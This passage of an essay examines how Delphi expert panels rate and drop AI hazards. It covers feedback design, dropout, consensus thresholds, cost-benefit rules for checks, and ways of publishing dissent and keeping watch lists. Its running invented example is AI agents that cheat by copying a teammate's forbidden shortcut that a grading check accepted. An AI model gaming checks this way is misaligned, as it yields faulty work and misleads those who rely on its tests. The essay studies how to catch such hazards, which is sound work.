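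However, people in larger groups may have read less carefully. When the reasons were varied, people in groups of 13 took an average of 58 minutes, while those in groups of 16 took 50 and those in groups of 19 took 47. But the times didn't fall steadily with group size, since groups of ten took only 35 minutes. Even the varied condition had just three different reasons on each side, which the researchers repeated in the larger groups. A risk panel could have far more to read. If 20 panelists all explain their ratings of 60 hazards, each has 1,140 reasons from colleagues to read, which takes over three hours at ten seconds per reason.

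### Questions without an answer key

All the evidence on accuracy comes from questions that somebody could eventually check. Even after ten years, we may not know whether the warning about the cheating agents was right, because if companies take precautions, the harm may never occur even if it was.

The evidence that people follow false numbers carries over fairly well to AI hazards, because people can move toward a median without knowing the right answer. The pull could even be stronger for an unfamiliar hazard, since panelists have less knowledge of their own to weigh against the median.

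The evidence that feedback improves accuracy is harder to apply to new hazards. Feedback improves a group's answers when enough members know something relevant and the others can recognize it. Most people have some idea how tall a skyscraper is, but on a new hazard, one panelist may have seen the relevant experiment while the other 19 have never heard of it. Their median may then reflect little more than a general attitude toward new warnings.

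A team can partly close this gap by adding a few related questions whose answers it can check. For example, before an experiment like Vaid's, it could ask panelists to estimate what share of agents will cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. If the panel's estimates get worse after feedback, the team has reason to distrust the feedback on similar hazards. Good estimates would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the panel can judge how much harm will follow outside the laboratory.

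### Panelists who leave

The panel's answers can also converge because people leave. Suppose 14 of the 20 panelists consider the cheating agents a low priority and six consider them serious. Agreement is 70%, short of a 75% threshold for consensus. If four of the six then quit, agreement rises to 88% (14 of 16), and the panel reaches consensus without anyone changing their mind.

It is unclear how often this happens. Belton and colleagues cite an article by Humphrey-Murto and de Wit for the claim that dissenters are more likely to drop out when attrition is high, but they give no figures. Nasa and colleagues more cautiously list dissent, lack of time and lack of interest as reasons why people who leave may differ from those who stay. They add that studies seldom report such changes openly, which helps explain why the evidence is thin.

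Attrition can be high. OBrien mentions a study that lost about 80% of its panelists and two others with response rates of about 30%. Rutkowski and colleagues, however, kept all 33 of their participants for the second survey. They paid $30 for the first survey and $70 for the second, and sent reminders every five days until everyone had finished. They had invited 144 clinicians, so the 33 who took part may have been unusually willing, and two surveys are less of a burden than four.

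Any team can check for this bias with data it already has by comparing the first-round ratings of panelists who left with those of panelists who stayed. In the invented example, two-thirds of the panelists who rated the hazard as serious left, but none of the others did. The team can also recalculate the final result using each missing panelist's last rating. This assumes that those who left would not have changed their minds, which may be wrong, but if the consensus disappears when their ratings are included, readers should know. A short email asking panelists why they left is also worth sending, although busy people may not answer.

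### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can overlook good reasons even when everybody stays. In hidden-profile experiments, researchers give some facts to every member of a group and other facts to only one member each. The shared facts favor a poor choice, and the group can see the better choice only by putting the private facts together. Bolger and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Stasser and Titus for the typical result that members concentrate on what they all know and fail to share what each alone knows.

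Suppose four engineers are deciding whether a team of AI agents is safe to use. All four know that each agent has passed its tests. One also knows that the agents can read each other's work, another that the grading software once accepted a forbidden shortcut, and a third that agents copy whatever scores well. None of these facts is alarming alone, but together they suggest that cheating could spread. The engineers may still spend the whole meeting on the test results.

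Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Shared facts therefore have a large advantage even if nobody is biased toward them. People may also find a fact more believable when others confirm it, which nobody can do for a fact that only one person knows.

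The groups in these experiments talked, whereas Delphi panelists write their answers separately. That should help, because nobody can change the subject before a panelist writes down an unusual fact. But the study team can recreate the problem when it summarizes the answers. If it sends out the three most common reasons for each rating, it selects the reasons most panelists already knew. The same can happen if a language model writes the summary, because such models tend to leave out rare opinions.

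### Designing the feedback

A team can show panelists the arguments for and against a hazard before showing them the distribution of ratings. Panelists revise their ratings after reading the arguments, then can revise once more after seeing the distribution. An online questionnaire can do this within a single round. None of the experiments above compared this order with the reverse, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. The team at least learns which changes panelists made before they saw the distribution.

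To keep the reading manageable, the team can limit the exchange to contested hazards, including any that a single panelist rated as very serious. Ten hazards with six reasons each make 60 reasons, which take ten minutes to read at the same speed as before. The team should choose reasons for variety rather than popularity and leave out repetitions.

Feedback should quote each dissenting panelist's reasons in full, omitting only what would identify them. For example, a panelist might write, "Agents that never cheat alone may start after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so tests of single agents will miss it." A colleague who disagrees with this can explain why. A summary such as "One panelist is concerned about imitation" is only slightly shorter and gives the others nothing to evaluate.

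Teams should also be careful how they ask panelists to justify unusual ratings. Hsu and Sandford quote a version that asks for reasons for "remaining outside the consensus", which makes agreement sound normal. A more neutral question is "What do you know or assume that other panelists may not?" The team should ask a few people near the median too, because if only dissenters have to answer, the easiest way to avoid the extra work is to agree. Panelists also need an option for "I don't know enough to rate this". Some will overuse it, but without it a rating of 3 can mean either that a panelist examined the hazard and found it minor or that they have no idea.

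Finally, the team can record each change and the reason for it, as Fish and colleagues did. The following entries are invented.

| Panelist | First rating | After reading reasons | After seeing the distribution | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 | "Nobody else seems worried." |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 7 | "I had only thought about agents working alone." |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | "We looked for this in our own systems and did not find it." |

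Panelist 12 learned something from the reasons given, but panelist 7, who raised the hazard, yielded to the group's ratings. Panelist 15 has evidence that the others should see before they rate the hazard again. The team could ask panelist 7 whether anything in the argument now looks wrong and, if not, should publish the 9 alongside the 6. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and some won't admit that they followed the crowd, so the ratings from each stage are more reliable than the explanations. If most ratings moved only after panelists saw the distribution, the team should not present the final agreement as the result of an exchange of arguments.

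## Deciding which hazards stay on the list

After the last round of ratings, the study team decides which hazards to publish. Suppose two of the 20 panelists rated the cheating agents 9 on the 1-to-9 scale, and the other 18 rated them 3. The median is 3, and the mean is (2 × 9 + 18 × 3)/20 = 3.6. All the common rules would drop this hazard, whether or not the 18 had good reasons for their ratings.

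### What the usual rules do

The cut-offs in this table are typical examples.

| Rule for staying on the list | Result for the cheating agents |
|---|---|
| At least three panelists named the hazard | Two mentions at most, so it fails |
| At least 70% of panelists rate it 7 or higher | 10% do, so it fails |
| The median is 7 or higher, and the middle half of the ratings spans no more than two points | The median is 3 and the span is zero, so it fails, and the panel appears to agree that it is minor |
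| Panelists vote for three hazards each, and a hazard needs three votes | Two votes at most, so it fails |
| The ten hazards with the highest mean stay | The mean is 3.6, so it fails unless most other ratings are very low |

Requiring a minimum number of mentions is the crudest of these rules, because it removes hazards before anyone has rated them. On the invented panel, a minimum of two would remove 30 of the 60 hazards, and a minimum of three would remove 42.

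A percentage threshold at least uses the panel's judgment, but there is no standard cut-off. *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine* (Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues, 2020) gives a common range of 51% to 80%, or 11 to 16 people on this panel of 20. With so few panelists, chance also affects which hazards pass. If 75% of all experts on a subject considered a hazard serious, it would still miss a 70% threshold on about one in five randomly chosen panels of 20. If only 65% did, it would pass on about four in ten.

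The median can stay the same even when a large minority disagrees. If nine of the 20 panelists gave the cheating agents a 9, the median would still be 3. The spread of the middle half of the ratings would show a split that large, but it changes only when at least five panelists dissent.

A top-three vote partly reflects how strongly panelists feel. A hazard that every panelist ranks fourth gets no votes, while one with two determined supporters gets two. But 20 panelists have only 60 votes, so no more than 20 hazards can get three votes each. If the list has a fixed length, a hazard's place on it depends on its competitors. If the team splits one popular hazard into two entries, both may make the top ten and push out another hazard whose ratings have not changed.

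Khodyakov and colleagues compared five types of consensus measure, including medians, means and percentages of agreement. Depending on the measure, a panel had reached consensus on almost every question or on none. They recommend choosing the measure before collecting data, so that nobody can pick the one with the most convenient result. They also warn that a scale with fewer points makes consensus more likely. If a team replaced a nine-point scale with "low", "medium" and "high", panelists who had given a 1 and a 3 might agree on "low".

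### Agreement is not importance

Agreement is how close the ratings are to each other, and importance is how high they are. If all twenty panelists rate a hazard 3, they agree that it is minor. If ten rate it 9 and ten rate it 1, they disagree deeply about a hazard that could be the worst on the list. A rule that requires 70% of panelists to give a 7 or higher drops both hazards, and the final list doesn't show readers which one was dropped despite high ratings from half the panel.

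People can also agree with a statement while disagreeing about how much it matters. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* tracks one item through three rounds. By the second round, every panelist agreed or strongly agreed with it, but their ratings of its importance still ranged from 1 to 6.

Counting ratings from people who don't know the subject also makes a hazard's support look smaller. Suppose 12 of the 18 panelists who gave the cheating agents a 3 had never thought about groups of agents. Without those 12, two of the remaining eight panelists rated the hazard a 9, so its support rises from 10% to 25%. If 17 of the 18 had never thought about groups of agents, its support would be two of three, or 67%. That is still below the threshold, but a regulator would probably react differently to "two of the three people who know this area" than to "two of 20".

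Khodyakov and colleagues nevertheless advise against offering "I do not know" as an answer. They argue that panelists are experts or have relevant experience, so they should be able to answer every question. Those who worry about being wrong can give their best guess and revise it in the next round. This makes sense for a panel of heart surgeons rating heart operations, but a panel on AI risks may include lawyers, economists and security specialists, and hardly anyone is an expert on all 60 hazards. Guesses from panelists who don't know a hazard well could then outvote the two people who have studied it.

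As an alternative, Khodyakov and colleagues mention letting panelists skip questions and reporting how many answered each one. This gives some of the same information, but a panelist may also leave a question blank because they are tired or find it confusing. Several experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues said their ratings for AI welfare reflected uncertainty about how the question was framed, not a judgment that the risk was unimportant. A team could offer separate answers for "I don't know this area" and "I don't understand the question".

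The team should report these answers without giving extra weight to panelists who call themselves experts. Khodyakov and colleagues note objections that measures of expertise can be unreliable and that confident people's ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

### How the OECD got to ten risks

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, measured disagreement separately from importance when it surveyed its Expert Group on AI Futures. Staff and members first drew up 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. According to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024), members rated each item from 0 to 10 on importance, which combined the size of its possible impact with its probability, and on actionability, or how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it. Staff also calculated the variance of each item's ratings to find subjects worth debating.

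By June 2024, the list had 38 risks, and the group was working on a report about the ten most important, according to a later summary from the OECD (2024). Neither summary explains why the list had five fewer risks than before or gives the exact rule for choosing the ten. Staff may simply have merged some risks. The OECD published the finished report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, on November 14, 2024.

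The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists the ten: cyberattacks, disinformation, races between developers, misaligned objectives, concentration of power, failures in critical systems, surveillance, governments that can't keep up, opaque systems and inequality. These are reasonable priorities, but none is specifically about AI systems that interact with each other, or about people losing skills. The cut didn't necessarily remove those hazards, since they may not have been among the 38. Some members had made a related complaint about the early survey results, that people tend to favor what they already know.

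The OECD applied a stricter filter when it drafted scenarios for discussion. Staff drew on items that ranked in the top 20% for importance and the top half for actionability. This filter leaves out grave dangers that governments don't yet know how to deal with, although those may be the ones that most need research. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority, and staff agreed.

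The group met again on the day the report came out. Participants asked for a process for handling disagreements and agreed that AI agents were a relevant subject for future work. One expert suggested publishing the distribution of answers instead of relying on consensus (OECD, 2025). By March 2025, the group had an in-depth study of agents on its agenda (OECD, 2025). The short list of priorities didn't stop the group from taking up other subjects, but this depended on the group continuing to meet, and many Delphi panels disband after the last questionnaire.

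### What a check is worth

A panel that disagrees about a hazard may still agree that somebody should look into it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the check costs and what it could prevent. A check is worth its cost when

chance the hazard is real × loss × share of the loss that early action avoids > cost of the check.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that cheating spreads among agents in real companies as it did in Vaid's experiment, that this would cost $50 million, and that early action would avoid half of the loss. Suppose also that a test of agents working in teams costs $30,000. Both the panel and these numbers are invented. The expected benefit of acting early is 0.02 × $50 million × 0.5 = $500,000, about 17 times the cost of the test.

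The break-even chance is the cost divided by the loss that early action would avoid, or $30,000/$25 million = 0.12%. Suppose the 18 skeptics each put the chance at 0.5% and the two worried panelists put it at 20%. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 40, but all are above 0.12%, so by this rule all 20 panelists should support the test, and the team doesn't need them to agree on the chance.

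To apply the rule, the team has to ask for probabilities and losses separately, because a rating of 3 could mean "unlikely but terrible" or "certain but trivial". ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, also combines the two. Saeri and colleagues summarize its advice as ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. Unlike that advice, the rule for checks also takes into account whether early action would help. If nobody could do anything about a hazard, learning of it early would avoid none of the loss, so the check would have no value.

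### Where the rule goes wrong

Every input except the price of the test is a guess. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel's probabilities summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the guesses.

| Guesses | Expected benefit | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance, $50 million loss, half avoidable | $500,000 | Yes |
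| The chance is 0.1% instead | $25,000 | No |
| All three inputs are half as large | $62,500 | Yes |
| All three inputs are a third as large | About $18,500 | No |
| One chance in 100 million, $10 trillion loss, half avoidable | $50,000 | Yes |

An error in one input has to be large to change the answer, but moderate errors in several inputs add up if they go in the same direction. A panelist who is attached to a hazard may well overestimate its probability, the damage it would do and the value of acting early.

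The last row shows a more serious problem. With a large enough imagined loss, the rule justifies a check on almost anything, because nobody can tell a chance of one in 100 million from zero. When deciding on a first inexpensive check, a team can limit the loss it enters to, say, $50 million. Whether a potentially catastrophic hazard gets that check then depends on its probability, and the result can justify spending more. The limit will undervalue some real catastrophes, but it still allows a $30,000 test if the chance is above 0.12% and half the loss is avoidable. The team can also ask for a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about, because a tester can't check a claim like "AI could end civilization in ways we cannot imagine."

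The simple formula also assumes the test is always right. Suppose the test detects a real problem only 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and each false alarm leads companies to spend $1 million on unnecessary precautions. The expected benefit falls to $300,000, and the expected cost rises to $128,000 ($30,000 for the test and $98,000 for false alarms). The test is still worthwhile, but the break-even chance rises from 0.12% to 0.86%.

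The panelists' disagreement now matters, because the skeptics' estimate of 0.5% is too low to justify the test. The panel's median is also 0.5%, but its mean is 2.45%, so the decision to run the test would depend on which statistic the team used. The team then has to look at the reasons behind the 20% estimates.

Many small checks can also be expensive together. Testing all 30 single-mention hazards at $30,000 each would cost $900,000. If each hazard has an independent 2% chance of being real, there is a 55% chance that none is, and the team would then have to justify the spending to its funders. The expected benefit would still be $15 million, but most of it would go to companies and the public, while the study team would pay for the tests. The $15 million is also an overestimate if several hazards threaten the same $50 million, because it counts the same loss more than once.

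A better approach is to start with a cheaper review, in which an outside specialist reads the case for each hazard and searches for evidence. If each review takes two hours at $150 an hour, all 30 cost $9,000. The team can then rank the remaining hazards by expected benefit per dollar and test as many as it can afford. The formula helps the team compare hazards and see which guess matters most. But it is a poor way to prove that a particular check will pay for itself, and it leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as the loss of civil rights.

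### Separate rules for removal and priority

Keeping a hazard on a list takes far less work than testing it, so it should require support from fewer panelists. A team can set one threshold for making a hazard a priority and another for removing it. For example, a hazard becomes a priority if 70% of panelists rate it 7 or higher. The team removes a hazard only if 95% of the panelists who know the area say, after reading the case for it, that it deserves no further work. On a panel of 20 who all know the area, 19 would have to say so.

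The hazard of cheating agents would fall far short of the first threshold but stay on the list, because the two panelists who gave it a 9 would presumably want further work on it. The published report would have a short list of priorities and a longer list of hazards on which the panel hadn't agreed, and somebody would need to follow up the longer list. Duplicates and answers that don't name a hazard would be removed without a vote.

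Panels may need more rounds to agree on what to remove than on what to prioritize. Veugelers and colleagues had 20 emergency physicians decide what every hospital emergency department in the Netherlands needs. When the panel judged a facility or diagnostic test necessary, it almost always reached consensus in one round, but consensus that one was unnecessary took 2.45 rounds on average. For 13 of the 22 items judged unnecessary, the physicians first wanted to attach a condition, such as access to the same service by another route. Although they were deciding about equipment rather than hazards, a risk panel might also drop an item more readily if it could attach a condition, such as reviewing the hazard again once companies use larger teams of agents.

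The 95% rule does not protect a hazard with only one supporter, but the team could keep such a hazard on the basis of one well-argued case. The case would have to cover what causes the harm, who suffers it, why existing tests would miss it, and what result would show that the warning is wrong. Two people from outside the panel would check that it covers all four points, without judging whether the hazard is likely. The panelist who raised the cheating agents could write that honest agents may copy a teammate's successful cheat, that customers would receive faulty software, that companies test agents one at a time, and that the warning is wrong if agents in teams cheat no more often than agents alone.

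Letting a panelist keep a hazard on the list by writing a case for it is close to Gordon and Helmer's principle that a panel should reject an unusual opinion only after its proponent has failed to justify it. This method favors people who write well, so the team should offer to help with drafting. To avoid too many cases, the team could let each panelist keep one hazard this way, which would add at most 20 entries.

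### Places for hazards without data

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. It chooses eight of them from test data, which for the latest edition covered more than 2.8 million applications. Software professionals choose the other two in a survey. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains that test data reflects the past, because it can take years to develop a reliable test for a new weakness and run it on many applications. Some weaknesses may never show up in the data.

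Survey respondents again voted in failures of logging and alerting, which leave a company unaware of an attack. OWASP expects the data will always underrepresent that category. Respondents also overwhelmingly picked supply chain failures, such as an attack through a third-party component. This category had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for how easily attackers can exploit the failures and how much damage they do. By contrast, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a list of 25 software weaknesses calculated from 39,080 vulnerability records. That method is easier to reproduce, but it can't list a weakness that nobody has recorded.

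Even with reserved places, a list of ten leaves things out. SecurityBrief quotes project lead Brian Glas as saying that the poor handling of errors and other exceptional conditions was just outside the top ten for several years before it got in. According to Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026), the latest edition added two "awareness items" on risks outside the ten, including one on vibe coding, in which people have AI write their software and may not check the code closely. Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, acknowledged in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that the team had no data showing that AI-written code caused significantly more risk than human-written code.

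A risk panel could copy the eight-and-two split, but a survey would be a poor way to fill the two places. OWASP surveyed 221 security experts, according to the same article. A vote like that can pick up a danger that many practitioners see and automated tests miss, but a hazard that only two people have noticed would lose again. The team could instead choose the two hazards with the highest expected benefit per dollar of checking, or ask outside reviewers to choose from the argued cases. The ninth and tenth hazards by rating would lose their places, so the team should list them separately. It should also label the reserved entries clearly, or readers may assume that the panel agreed on all ten.

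### Reopening a settled item

Veugelers and colleagues treated an item as settled once 70% of their panel agreed, but two panelists could reopen it by giving similar reasons. Two similar suggestions for changing an item also put it back on the questionnaire, whatever the level of agreement. For instance, 79% of panelists agreed on the definition of a room for treating patients contaminated with chemical, biological or nuclear material. More than one had suggested a similar change, so the discussion continued, and the team split the item into a minimum and a maximum version. Agreement was 90% on both in the next round, then 100% and 95% in the round after that.

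In the first round, 85% of the physicians thought that an emergency department needed a plastic surgeon. The team then added an option, suggested by panelists, under which a surgeon only had to be available somewhere in the region. With that condition, 95% agreed that an emergency department did not need its own. If the team had closed the item as soon as agreement passed 70%, it would have published the opposite conclusion.

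These rules didn't lead to endless arguments. No panelist formally asked to reopen a settled item, even in an extra final round that offered the chance. All 20 physicians answered every round, although one needed 15 reminders. But the eight rounds before the final one took 17 months, which would be too long for a list of AI hazards. Much of that time went into agreeing on definitions and waiting for people to open the questionnaire, so a risk panel that only adds a right to reopen items would need less.

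The two-person rule also has a drawback. The team dropped answer options that fewer than two panelists had chosen, so a lone panelist could write an objection for the others to read but could not force a discussion. On a risk panel, one person should be able to reopen an item by providing evidence that the others have not seen, but reopening it with an earlier argument should still require two panelists. Under this rule, if Vaid's experiment had come out a month after the final ratings, any panelist could have sent it to the study team, which could have asked the panel to rate only that hazard again.

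## Recording dissent and following up single warnings

A hazard that the panel neither prioritizes nor rejects needs a published account of the disagreement and someone to check whether new evidence settles it. Most Delphi studies provide neither. As Nasa and colleagues point out, researchers tend to count a study as successful when the panel agrees, so they have little reason to plan for disagreement.

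### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

In 1970 Murray Turoff described a version of the method called the Policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. Turoff thought that such questions have no experts, only informed advocates. The decision-maker wants to see every option and the strongest case for and against it, but doesn't want the panel to make the decision. The study team therefore looks for the best opposing arguments instead of a group answer. A panel may still end in agreement, or it may start in agreement and find that the question is harder than everyone thought.

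The team states the issue, collects the options and asks panelists for their initial positions. It then finds out where they disagree, asks for their reasons, and has them rate those reasons before they reconsider the options. Panelists rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each reason is, and how confident they are that the reason is true. They can answer "no judgment", but the scales have no neutral midpoint.

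A panel on AI hazards would benefit from rating importance and confidence separately. Eighteen of the 20 invented panelists gave the cheating agents a 3 on the scale from 1 to 9. Perhaps 12 of them think copied cheating would be serious but doubt that it happens, while the other six think it would hardly matter. An experiment could change the minds of the 12 but probably not of the six, and with only a single rating the panel can't tell the two groups apart.

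A Policy Delphi takes a lot of work. In a 1970 exercise on civil defense, respondents wrote about eight times as much material as the team had sent them. Turoff found that people with strong views often assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem. They realize only in the third round that the other side has a case, and then start to argue more carefully, so a team that stops after two rounds may miss the best arguments. If the team ignores a strong minority view, the dissenters often leave.

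Turoff had in mind questions such as whether a city should build a highway, which depend partly on what people value. Questions about hazards, such as whether AI agents copy each other's cheating, are factual, so a risk panel's map of the arguments is most useful when it shows which test would settle the disagreement.

### Twenty-nine experts on European AI governance

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi to study how Europe should govern AI. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so the study had 29 respondents in all.

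The team let new people join in the second round because it wanted as many perspectives as possible. It gave the panel only general findings from the first round, not the full results, because there was too much material, the second round was about specific policies, and newcomers could not refine answers they had never given. These are good reasons, but leaving out the full results weakened the exchange of arguments. Someone who made an unusual point in the first round could not count on the others reading it, and ten of the 22 first-round respondents did not return to defend theirs. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the ratings of the seven new and 12 returning respondents, but in groups that small only a large difference would have been noticeable.

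The team was looking for disagreement, but it still used prepared lists. It asked respondents to choose up to three of eight risks to democratic societies and, in another question, to rank seven emerging issues. A panelist worried about something else could raise it only in the comment fields or in one of the five general open questions.

In the comment fields, a few respondents wrote that dependence on generative AI could erode people's agency and cause their cognitive abilities to decline, which is close to deskilling. The nearest item on the list of risks was about citizens' knowledge and their ability to form their own judgments. The concern gets one sentence in the article, and the second questionnaire turned to policy, so nobody found out how many of the panel shared it. The comment fields let respondents raise a new hazard, but seeking dissent did not by itself open the list of risks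 to additions. Someone still needed to put the hazard to the whole panel.

The comments also showed problems with the rankings. Citizen participation ranked last among the priorities for AI governance, yet several respondents stressed its importance in their comments. One explained that governments first need mechanisms that can make use of it. Respondents also complained that the rankings were hard to answer because many options seemed equally important to them, and the team dropped ranking questions in the second round.

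Separate scales for desirability and likelihood worked better. Among respondents, 86% considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% considered it likely.

Even this study labeled its results by level of consensus. The team added the percentages for neighboring answers on a five-point scale and called a total above 80% high consensus. Asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% of respondents chose "unlikely" and 41% were neutral. The table therefore reports high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", although half of that group had not taken a side. Readers can see this split because the table also gives the percentage for each answer.

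### Ways to publish a disagreement

Publishing the full distribution of ratings takes almost no extra work, and it can correct the impression given by a consensus label. Snape, Kirkham and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, ran a Delphi study on public involvement in health research. They did not seek consensus, but they defined two levels of it in advance. "Clear" consensus required 60% of the panel to endorse or reject a statement, and "critical" consensus required 70%, with at least 55% choosing the strongest answer. They illustrated the definitions with two statements rated by 301 people.

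| Statement | Agree strongly | Agree somewhat | Neither | Disagree | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public involvement can make a major difference to how services use research | 144 | 120 | 26 | 11 | Clear |
| The public should be actively involved in publicly funded research that may affect their health | 186 | 70 | 24 | 21 | Critical |

The statement with the stronger label had more enthusiastic supporters but almost twice as many opponents. Snape and colleagues also showed panelists how each of five groups had answered, including members of the public and research managers, so a view common in one group was not lost in the average.

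A team can also list the items that divided its experts most. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities for AI reliability and security, lists the topics whose ratings had the highest variance (spread around the mean). The experts disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms, and less about how to evaluate risks.

Variance finds large splits but can miss small minorities. With two ratings of 9 and 18 of 3, the cheating agents have a variance of 3.24. A hazard that ten panelists rate 3 and ten rate 7 has a variance of 4, so it ranks higher, although nobody considers it extremely serious. A measure used with the Policy Delphi works better here. It takes the mean rating in each group of panelists and adds up the differences between every pair of groups. Suppose the two people who gave the cheating agents a 9 belong to a group of three who study AI agents, and the third gave a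 3. That group's mean is 7, while the security specialists and the group of lawyers and economists each have a mean of 3, so the total is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. For the other hazard, the total is below 2 if the ratings of 7 are spread as evenly as possible across groups of three, nine and eight. However, one person can greatly shift the mean of a group of three. The team should also define the groups before it sees the ratings, because if it keeps redrawing them, it will eventually find a split somewhere.

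Numbers don't explain why people disagree. For that, the team needs a written statement from the minority.

| Form | What readers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | How many people disagree, and how strongly | No reasons |
| Unsigned minority statement | The argument and the evidence for it | Readers can't judge the writer's expertise or interests |
| Signed reservation | The argument and who stands behind it | The writer gives up anonymity, which may deter junior experts |
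| General disclaimer | That some contributors may disagree | Nothing about what they disagree with |

A Delphi panel should normally use the first two together and let dissenters sign if they wish. A 150-word limit keeps statements short enough to print next to the hazard instead of in an appendix. The majority should get the same space to reply, because an unanswered objection can look stronger than it is.

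Signed reservations suit bodies whose membership is already public. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) mentions notes of dissenting opinions in its proposals for the UN's panel. It also suggests that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority. This rule prevents one member from blocking publication, but up to a third of the council may object to the text, so readers need the notes of dissent.

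### Dissent in the International AI Safety Report

The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* allow for dissent. In its notice on the report's procedures, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government says the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Contributors should work toward consensus, but the report can note dissenting views if differences remain. The government also described the interim edition as highlighting areas of uncertainty, consensus or dissent.

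The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. Its more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content, under a chair with ultimate responsibility, and incorporated reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". The table of contents has no section for dissenting statements, so readers have to look for disagreements in the subject chapters. Because of the disclaimer, contributors aren't held to every sentence, but readers can't tell from it whether one adviser objected to something or 20 did.

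A hazard can also be missing from a report because of the report's scope. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out some subjects that the previous edition covered, such as bias, privacy and environmental impacts. It includes a note about the narrower scope. Without that note, someone comparing the two editions might conclude that experts had stopped worrying about these subjects.

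Other documents leave out disagreement by design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aimed to bring together points of broad consensus, and its draft was circulated to all conference participants and revised several times. The result is a useful guide to what researchers from different countries can work on together, but it can't serve as a list of everything that worries them.

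### The ice sheets in the 2007 climate report

Climate scientists had a similar problem in 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, but models could not reproduce this well, and scientists disagreed about what would happen next. The IPCC's range allowed for ice to keep flowing into the sea at about the rate observed between 1993 and 2003, but excluded any rapid acceleration.

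The panel made this omission because it judged that scientists understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper limit for sea level rise, and an invented number would have implied knowledge that nobody had. It noted the omission in the table of projections and added in the text that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimeters if the extra ice flow grew in line with global temperature.

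But a range is easier to repeat than the note attached to it, so an engineer who saw only "18 to 59 centimeters" could have taken 59 as the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticized the omission that year in *The Limits of Consensus*, arguing that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than agreement. The IPCC's 2021 report kept a likely range but added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 could not be ruled out with very high emissions.

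An AI panel can do the same with its ranking. It should put the line "This ranking excludes 14 hazards on which the panel did not agree" directly under the table's title, and then name the hazards. It doesn't have to invent a probability for any of them.

### What goes on a watch list

A published dissent records a view at one point in time, so somebody has to return to it when evidence appears. A watch list is a way to assign that job. The entry below covers the invented panel's hazard, as the team might have written it in the summer of 2026. The thresholds are also invented.

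| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard, in its author's words | "AI agents learn to cheat by watching other agents." |
| Mechanism | An agent sees that a teammate's forbidden shortcut passed the check, and copies it |
| Ratings | Two panelists gave a 9 and 18 gave a 3 |
| Would raise concern | In at least two models, agents who see an accepted cheat break the rule at least 20 percentage points more often than agents who see only honest work |
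| Would lower concern | The difference is close to zero, with a margin of error of five points or less |
| Owner | A named engineer at a testing institute, with a deputy |
| Review date | In six months, or within two weeks of a relevant result |
| Removal | Two independent teams get the lowering result on models in common use, and the author has had a chance to reply |

Keeping the author's own wording helps prevent the hazard from being merged into another one again. The thresholds need to be set before any results arrive, or the worried panelists may treat a small difference as confirmation and the skeptics may dismiss a large one. The owner should be someone other than the author, who may find it hard to give up the idea. The author can stay anonymous and reply through the study team.

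The removal rule also determines how large a test has to be. If about 7% of agents cheat regardless of what they see, a test with 84 agents in each group has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, so it can't meet the rule. About 200 agents per group would reduce the margin to five points. Even if none of 84 agents cheats, the true rate could still be about 3.5%, or 350 cheats in 10,000 similar tasks.

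Panels can borrow two more rules from horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of important developments. William Sutherland and colleagues have published yearly scans of emerging issues in nature conservation since 2010. Their participants score suggestions for novelty as well as likely impact, so a familiar danger can't make the list just because everyone agrees it is serious. In some years, participants could also bring back a suggestion that had scored too low to be discussed.

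A risk panel can borrow the novelty score by asking, "Had you heard of this hazard before today?" If 17 of 20 panelists had not heard of it and rated it low, their ratings are first reactions, and the hazard should go on the watch list. If all 20 knew about it and still rated it low, the case for watching it is weaker. The team should keep removed entries in an archive with the reason for each removal, and reopen an entry when anyone sends evidence that the last review did not consider.

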